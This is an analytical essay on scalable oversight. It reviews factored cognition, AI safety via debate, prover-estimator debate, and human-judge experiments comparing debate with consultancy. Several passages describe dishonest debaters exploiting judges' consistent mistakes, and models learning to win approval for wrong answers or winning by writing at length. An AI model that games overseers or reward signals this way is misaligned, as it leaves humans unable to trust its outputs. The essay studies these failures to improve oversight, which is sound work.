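The "correct" answers in the DxHF experiment came from a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. Shi and colleagues describe these answers as the most popular votes. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a crowd that judged the answers without DxHF.

If the crowd's mistakes were random, this would make DxHF look worse than it is. Suppose the crowd's label is right with probability $q$ and an annotator is right with probability $a$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

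$$P(\text{agree}) = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

Agreement therefore rises by only $2q-1$ times the gain in the annotator's real accuracy. If 80% of the labels were right, a 4.7-point gain in agreement would mean a gain of about 7.8 points in accuracy.

But voters may well make the same mistakes. If most hurried voters miss the drug warning, as in the example based on Xing's model, the crowd's label will be wrong. An interface that helped people notice the warning would then lower their measured accuracy, while one that drew everyone's attention to the same attractive but unimportant claims could raise it. Shi and colleagues report that DxHF made choices less variable and brought them closer to the consensus. That is useful to a developer who wants to predict crowd votes, but it doesn't show that people understood the answers better. Testing DxHF on answers with planted errors,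 where the experimenter knows which answer is better, would show whether it improves people's judgment or only makes them agree more.

A list of claims also loses tone, style and coherence, and Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging them. Two replies to a grieving person might both say that loss is painful, there is no correct way to mourn and friends can help. Their lists of claims would be almost identical even if one reply was warm and the other impersonal. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims and never read the text as a whole. Others found the extra information distracting when the comparison was simple, and several said they would use DxHF only for complicated questions.

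### Dividing the work among people

Everyone who used DxHF could read both answers in full. Factored cognition, a more radical form of decomposition, gives each person only a small subquestion and doesn't show them the rest. Its supporters hope that many people, each working for a few minutes, could together judge something none of them has time to understand, such as an expert's argument based on hundreds of documents. If that worked, developers could also train AI systems to do the small steps, which people can check.

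The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to rebut each step.

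Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. None of the judges saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted an argument only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim couldn't tell true from false. With the full two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It was right about 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

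These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose its rules for combining the judgments after seeing the results. The rules determined whether to follow a more or less sceptical judge at each step and how high that judge's estimate had to be. Other reasonable settings lowered accuracy to 59% or 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome was sensitive to whose judgment counted. Ought describes the method as brittle. The experiment also had no group of judges who read the whole review, so it can't show how much dividing the work reduced accuracy.

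Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar division of labour in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators could supervise any single step without reading the rest. The final summaries were usually sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human-written summaries, and many read more like lists of events than accounts of a story. Current models can process a whole book at once, so the work now matters mainly as an early example of supervising a long task in small pieces.

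### What falls between the parts

Critics of decomposition argue that some judgments depend on the whole, so a person who sees only a part can't make them, however carefully she thinks. In one of Ought's failures, for example, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it by quoting a review that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Out of context, these words suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it.

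Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph describes the many small cruelties that a film's heroine suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, although no sentence in it states that the film is good. A judge who sees only a few extracts has little reason to agree that it is favourable.

Other flaws are in how the steps connect. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Together they seem to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The rebutting expert couldn't explain this because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that the link was missing. Judges overlooked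 missing evidence like this in eight of nine false claims that got through at one setting.

An argument can be doubtful even when each of its steps is probably true, and people who judge the steps separately can miss this. Suppose an argument needs four independent steps to be true, and judges correctly give each a probability of 80%. Every step passes a 50% threshold, but the whole argument doesn't, because the chance that all four steps are true is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Multiplying the judges' probabilities would show this, but only if they are well calibrated, and the wide disagreement in Ought's experiment suggests that its judges' probabilities weren't.

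Requiring every step to pass can lead judges to reject long arguments that are sound. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep. If each claim rests on three subclaims, that means $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ steps. Even if judges accepted each sound step 99% of the time, a completely sound argument would pass only about 30% of the time. More judges per step would reduce random mistakes, but not those caused by missing context.

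Ought proposed making the steps simpler and letting rebuttals explain what is wrong instead of only quoting the text, but had not yet tested either change. The second seems more promising for gaps like the one in the argument about the Chinese ban. Simpler steps would make each judgment easier, but they need larger trees, which give a sound argument more chances to fail.

The critics' objection is much weaker when someone can still look at the whole. A person who reads the full text after scoring its parts, as in the mediating assessments protocol, can notice irony or a missing link that the separate scores don't capture. Adding this full reading is better for most AI feedback, since even a long answer takes only minutes to read. Nobody can do the same for an argument with thousands of steps. Checking every step would also take a lot of work, and one aim of debate is to avoid that work by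 having the judge follow only the branch that the debaters dispute.

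## How is debate meant to help a human judge?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for training AI systems on questions that people can't easily judge alone. It works like this:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
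5. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Training pushes each of them to win as often as possible.

The models debate only during training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2. People don't have to judge every training debate, because developers can train a second model to predict human verdicts, as in ordinary RLHF, and let it judge most of the debates.

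The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and the best strategy is to give a true answer and defend it as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. Under the proposed rules, a debater, unlike a lawyer, can choose which answer to defend, so no one has to argue for a falsehood. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one debater a wrong answer to test whether the honest debater can win.

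### Alaska or Bali

Irving and Askell explain the game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with the example of an AI assistant that helps people choose a holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Red points out that her passport won't arrive in time, which seems to decide it for Alaska. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red can't think of an answer, and Bali wins.

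The judge could have felt sure twice before the end while still missing something. The debate therefore continues, even if she feels sure, until the losing debater has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. People seldom reconsider a mistake they feel confident about, so it helps that someone else decides when to stop.

Red could have objected that Bali is too hot. Blue would have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Red would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have answered that it is January. Other objections could concern jet lag or the cost of the flight. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. If a debater always had ten possible things to say, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways.

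The judge can draw conclusions about the other paths from this one because Red chose it. A skilled debater can predict how each objection would fare and will pick the one most likely to win. If Red picks the passport objection and still loses, the other objections would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate individual moves in the board game Go can still learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play. But the inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Red didn't think of the best objection, the judge learns little from Red's defeat.

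### Why a short debate can settle a long argument

The clearest case is mathematical. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can add, and she can check whether a single number is prime, but she can't check a million. Alice gives a false total. She must then say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it herself. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given true counts in every round, and Bob would have had no false count to point out.

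To study debate in general, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a quick checking procedure, $H$, which gives 1 when it accepts Alice's side. In a debate of two statements about a question $q$, Alice can win if

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, there is some statement $x$ that the judge will accept whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Longer debates add further rounds of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". Irving and colleagues show that perfect play could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only in an impractically long time. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The main theoretical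 objections to debate concern these two assumptions.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% if not. Making debaters commit to an answer helps the honest one because it leaves fewer lies to refute.

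### How the judge's task changes

The annotator comparing the two lisinopril answers had to notice for herself that the kidney warning mattered. In a debate, the debater defending B would tell her that A leaves out a dangerous interaction, and she would have one fact to look up. She would also hear the opposing case from someone with a reason to argue it well, whereas a person who considers the opposite alone may not try very hard.

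*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults in it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a step that relies on outside code, and the first system cites that code's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can quickly check the version number without reading the whole change, because the debaters have done most of the slow thinking.

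Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent makes a difference. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and the judge can ask questions before she decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and traced many of the judges' errors in consultancies to one side's case getting too little attention. A consultant assigned to defend answer A has no reason to mention kidneys, so the judge will hear about them only if she thinks to ask. Consultancy resembles the ordinary situation in which one AI system tries to win a person's approval. It is also a fairly weak baseline, because a persuasive adviser with a wrong answer could leave the judge worse off than if she had worked alone.

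### Good judges and poor ones

Debate could also make a judge's faults worse. A judge who likes having her prejudices confirmed will reward debaters who confirm them, and training will reinforce that behavior. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. It would help judges above some threshold of ability, by exposing their biases and extending their reasoning, and mislead judges below it. They call this idea "only intuition". The threshold could differ by question, or there could be a wide range of ability in which debate partly helps and partly misleads.

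In hiring, debate could either counter racial bias or reinforce it. In the field experiment with White-sounding and African American-sounding names, employers never had to defend their choices. If a debater had to argue openly against a candidate because of their name, some judges might reject the argument as plainly racist, but others might find it persuasive.

A related worry is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Because a debate follows only one path, an honest debater may lose by relying on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, selecting the better ones or taking a majority vote. If judges make independent mistakes, voting helps only when each is right more than half the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge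 is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Irving and Askell are hopeful about selecting and training judges because selection and training both worked in forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. Nobody knew whether the same would be true of skill at judging debates.

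### What makes a fair test

Irving and Askell proposed that people should play all the roles at first, since the AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language. They list several conditions for an informative experiment:

- The experimenter knows the right answer. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether the debate found it.
- The wrong answer is plausible. If it isn't, the honest side will win however poor the judge is.
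- The debaters know more than the judge, who could otherwise just answer the question.
- A complete argument would be too long for the debate, so that neither side can simply write out a proof.
- The judge can check some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and she hasn't, she learns nothing from hearing them argue about it.
- The liar has no "tells", such as an odd tone of voice or a long pause before answering.

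They would also like realistic questions and enough data, but admit that a single experiment may not be able to meet every condition.

Tells, the signs that give away a liar, are a particular problem when people stand in for AI systems. In a game that Irving and Askell tried, two players argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A judge could have ruined the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. An AI liar might not hesitate. Human experts may also be unpractised liars, so an honest player's win against one wouldn't show that honesty is the best strategy.

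Removing tells can make it harder for debaters to notice a judge's misunderstanding, as Irving and Askell learned from the pilot in which a layperson sided with the lying expert. The experts debated whether two classes of computing problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. To avoid tells, they wrote out their debate with very little input from the layperson who was present, and other judges read the transcript later. The honest expert therefore couldn't see that the layperson had misread the question. In the next debate, one judge could ask questions throughout, and a second set of judges saw only the finished transcript.

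### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half contains the false count, because the theory gives him unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that when people with ordinary limits debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both sides knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could say where it was.

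They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number $X$ and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$ and none larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which could find the factors. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the test works.

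Barnes and Christiano think a judge would probably see through this trick, because checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An honest argument could also run to dozens of steps and depend on nearly all of them. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss the error 90% of the time.

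In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, he could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. Alice's argument needs both claims to be true, so those probabilities are too low to support it, and she can't show they are wrong without knowing where the factors are.

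Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice has. But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every step a little. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, each with a probability of 99.9%, its probability is about 90%. Lowering the probability of each step to 99% reduces it to 37%. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it, meaning one that survives small changes in these probabilities. There might be a stable argument for a program with many overlapping tests, because the argument doesn't rest on any single test. If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but the honest physics arguments seem to be fragile, so the method might reject many of them.

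This is a theoretical result. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

### Mistakes that judges make consistently

Collecting more judgments averages out random mistakes but not consistent ones, and debaters trained to win can learn to exploit the consistent ones. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask. If debaters learn to steer every dispute towards that 1%, she could be wrong about most of the questions she has to decide. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI research, training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

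One response, from Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to require arguments that still hold when the judge makes some mistakes. The debater attacking a claim may overturn a small share of the judge's answers, and the claim wins only if its argument survives. Irving acknowledges that this allowance might cover the judge's errors on ordinary questions but not on the strange ones that trained debaters would ask.

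Another response is to use several judges with different backgrounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues shows that consistent errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that varied juries might reduce the risk. This depends on the jurors making different mistakes, as the eleven independent judges did, and choosing jurors who merely seem different may not be enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even panels of AI judges from different model families were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. People may vary more than AI models do, but laypeople who have never heard of the lisinopril interaction could still all miss it. Adding a pharmacist to the jury would probably help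 more than adding another ten laypeople.

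## Do human judges reach better answers after an AI debate?

The first experiments with human judges, in 2022, found that arguments for opposing answers didn't help. Later experiments found gains, typically of around 7 to 10 percentage points. These experiments differ in what the judge could see and in what the researchers compared debate with, and both differences matter a good deal when interpreting the gains.

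### Early experiments without a gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and questions with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Freelance writers argued for each answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could always see the whole story. In one condition they also saw the quotations, and in another the quotations and the arguments.

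Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding arguments didn't help. The typical worker spent 54 seconds on a question with quotations and 57 seconds when there were also arguments, so reading the arguments probably left less time for the story. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate than those who were quick.

These weren't really debates, because neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues therefore added a counter-argument to each argument. They also allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges. Judges could decline to answer, and the scoring at first made it worth answering whenever they were at least 60% sure:

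| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and with only 16 judges the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Changing the scoring had a clearer effect. When the researchers scored answers so that judges gained by answering only if they were at least 75% confident, wrong answers fell to about 13% both with and without arguments, though judges also gave fewer right answers. Poorly written arguments are unlikely to explain the lack of a benefit, because the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 for quality on average.

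### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used similar stories but didn't let the judge read them. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the software marked their quotations as genuine. A round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The researchers also left out questions that a sentence or two could settle.

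Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and revised it after each round. She could then stop or pay for another round. Her score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue. A round that raised this probability from 80% to 83% would just about pay for itself.

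Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers started running debates in February 2023 and devised the consultancy condition only in June, which wasn't ideal. But judges had had more practice by then, which should have favoured consultancy.

In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the other side could not answer the point that had convinced them. Irving and Askell's rule that a debate ends only when the losing debater has nothing left to say would have prevented this, but it would also have made debates longer.

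Human judges did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. It fits this explanation that judges did better with human experts than with GPT-4 as debaters, but worse with human experts as consultants. The judges' mistakes fit it too. In human debates, 46% of the mistakes happened after the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In human consultancies, 52% happened because the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a better consultant would obscure more.

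Stronger models seem to have closed that gap. In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the debaters were language models and only the debaters could read the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

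### Why hidden information makes the test easier

A judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%. Almost any genuine quotation gives such a judge new information, so her answers can improve a great deal even if her reasoning doesn't. The judges in the 2022 experiments could look for evidence themselves, which left less for the debaters to contribute.

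Hidden information also makes consultancy look worse, because the judge can't look for a passage that the consultant leaves out, whereas an opponent in a debate will quote it. Debates revealed only 61% as much of the story as consultancies did, so their advantage came from which passages the judge saw.

The test is still relevant because AI systems already know many things that the people who rate them don't, and a large part of debate's purpose is to get the right facts to the judge. But the judge in these experiments could rely on every quotation. An annotator comparing the lisinopril answers would be in the same position only if each debater had to cite a drug reference and the software checked the citation. Otherwise she would see two confident claims about kidneys and couldn't tell which was invented.

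### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Someone who believes firmly in masks could easily get that wrong. The researchers took the correct answers from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

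Each judge gave a first answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The models had relevant sources and cited them. Judges could ask questions in both conditions. A session took about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
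| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The overall 10-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant in the researchers' test. But all 896 judgments came from 68 people, so the figures are less certain than the number of judgments suggests.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate had a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among judges with mainstream beliefs. Only 6.9 points of that came from judges improving after a debate, and the rest came from their doing worse after a consultancy. Sceptics improved by 7.0 points after a debate. It's uncertain whether debate's advantage depends on prior belief, since the difference between the two groups wasn't significant in a test that allowed for each person judging many claims.

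Consultancy looks as if it did nothing overall, but that average hides two large effects. Adding up the reported subgroups, judges went from about 62% right to 84% when the consultant was defending the truth, and from 61% to 37% when it wasn't. Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which the researchers set at about half the time. If judges had responded in the same way to a consultant who was right in $x$ of all cases, their accuracy would have been

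$$0.84x + 0.37(1-x)$$

This reaches debate's 70% when $x$ is about 0.7. So an adviser who is right more often than that would serve people better than a debate between a right and a wrong answer, at least on claims like these. But people often can't tell how reliable an AI adviser is on a given question, and debate doesn't require them to know.

Judges were overconfident in both conditions, though less so after debates. Their average squared error was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Reporting 50% confidence every time would have given 0.25, and reporting 70% every time after a debate would have given 0.21. The confidence ratings were therefore poor estimates of probability, perhaps partly because people didn't read the 0–100 scale as a probability.

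### Little-known technologies

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is newer and used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They collected usable answers from 507 people on ten topics that few people know well, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. Each question offered a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

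People chose one of two statements and rated their confidence, then read a finished debate of three rounds, in which each debater had up to 100 words per turn. Unlike the judges in the COVID-19 experiment, they couldn't question the debaters. People in the consultancy condition could question the consultant, who defended one of the statements. The experiment used no hidden text or certified quotations, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

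Two further groups read a debate and gave a second answer before going on to a discussion. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. These are the scores before and after the debate or consultancy, leaving out the effect of any discussion:

| Condition | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
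| Debate, later discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

(The groups add up to 493, slightly fewer than the 507 the paper reports.)

The paper's main result is the 16-point rise in the first row, the only one of the five changes that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But this group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, either because they were unlucky or because they found the false statements particularly tempting. Even after the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, which guessing could plausibly produce.

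Part of the rise could therefore be a return towards chance. If the debates had only confused people, and some had picked again at random, more would have switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, because more people began with a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 23 people who changed their answers, 19 went from wrong to right, whereas random picking would have produced about 13 or 14 such changes. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 70 tries, so confusion alone is a poor explanation.

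The second and third rows are more reassuring. These people read the same kind of debate and began almost exactly at chance. Together, they went from 51% to 59%. Neither group's gain is convincing alone, but across both groups, 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 21 abandoned a right one. With the first group included, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among 324 people. That rise is probably a better estimate than 16 points, and it is closer to the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

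No group answered twice without reading anything in between. Most people who only reread a question would presumably keep their answer, but some would change it, and the experiment can't show in which direction.

### The claim that the benefit carries over

Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might next be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People who had concluded from the debate that supersonic airliners really flew should find this question easier.

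After the debate, 58.4% of people got the related question right, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%, which includes chance. The researchers point out that people scored almost the same on the original questions. But the difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similarity isn't good evidence that the whole benefit carried over. People who started with the right general belief about the topic did slightly worse on the related question than on the original one.

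### Comparing debate with consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because accuracy rose significantly only in the debate group. But testing each group's change separately can't establish that the methods differ. The final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, are close enough that the gap could be due to chance in groups of this size. The debate group's change in accuracy was about 19 points better than the consultancy group's, which is a larger difference than chance would usually produce. However, the uncertainty runs from about 2 to 36 points, and some of the difference exists because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower.

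How people changed their minds is more informative than the final scores, and the same pattern appears in both recent experiments. The COVID-19 figures here combine the two belief groups:

| Experiment and condition | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Little-known technologies, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
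| Little-known technologies, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy did, but far fewer people abandoned a correct answer after a debate. That makes sense if a single adviser is persuasive whichever side it takes, and an opponent mainly reduces the harm when the adviser argues for the wrong one. So debate may be most useful for people whose first answer is already reasonable.

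### Votes and discussions after the debate

Many judges are still wrong after a debate, so one option is to combine several people's answers. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after them. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

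The debates produced most of these gains, which are the largest in the paper. Across the three groups the voters came from, about 59% of individuals were right after a debate. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the vote achieved. After the debates, weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups than an unweighted vote did. It had the same small advantage before the debates, so it isn't clear that the weighting made use of what people had learned.

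Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to keep. In one combined sample, 61% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence rating of 75 or more. For ratings of 85 or more, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgments had ratings that high. A project could accept confident judgments and send the rest to an expert, though about one in four of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

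Discussion changed accuracy little, whether judges talked with each other or with AI models. In one condition, small groups of judges discussed the question in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other, each person exchanged short messages with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, meaning three more of the 105 people were correct. Confidence rose by about five points in both conditions.

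Discussion did help with general-knowledge questions and annotation. One possible reason for the difference is that the judges had all just read the same debate, so they had few new facts or arguments to offer each other. They also had no agreed rules to apply, whereas Cicero's workers could point to the rule a partner had broken. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but it gives no reason to add a discussion after a debate.

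### Models as judges

AI models often serve as judges because they are cheaper than people, and the results are mixed. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% right after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a model label answers to code and logic problems as right or wrong, which it would need to do to provide a training signal. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts about its mathematics. Without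 a critic, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critics needed a word limit, because without one they learned to win by writing at length. The back-and-forth may matter less than hearing both sides. Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model judge did nearly as well on easier questions with two separate one-sided cases (82.2%) as with a debate (82.5%). None of these results show how people reason, because a model judge may have learned the answer in training, doesn't get tired, and can fail to check a claim for reasons unrelated to human attention.

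### Thinking harder or knowing more

A judge who changes her mind after a debate may have weighed the arguments carefully, or she may have learned one fact that settled the matter. If a debater points out the kidney warning, the annotator can correct her vote in a few seconds. The debate has then improved her fast judgment without prompting slow thinking. This is still useful if the fact is true and she has some reason to believe it.

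An experimenter could separate the two by giving one group the evidence from a debate without the arguments. Only the 2022 experiments did something like this, by showing some judges the quotations alone. The quotations helped judges but the arguments didn't, which is the most direct evidence available and favours information over reasoning. But judges had only 90 seconds in the first experiment and could search the story themselves in both, so the arguments had little chance to help.

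None of these experiments compared debate with the same amount of time spent working alone. A COVID-19 session took about 11 minutes, and the judges might have found some of their mistakes by spending that time thinking or reading the cited sources. The experiments on reflection suggest that thinking alone would have helped little, but reading the sources might have helped a lot. The time could also be used to ask more people. If three people's first answers were each right 63.2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 69% of the time, nearly as often as one judge after a debate. People with the same beliefs about COVID-19 probably share many mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

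Changes in judges' confidence provide a little more evidence. If judges were evaluating what they read, their confidence should rise mainly when they were getting closer to the truth. After consultancies in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy slipped, so judges seem to have become more certain because the case was fluent. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Hearing an opponent seems to have made judges somewhat more discriminating, although they were still overconfident.

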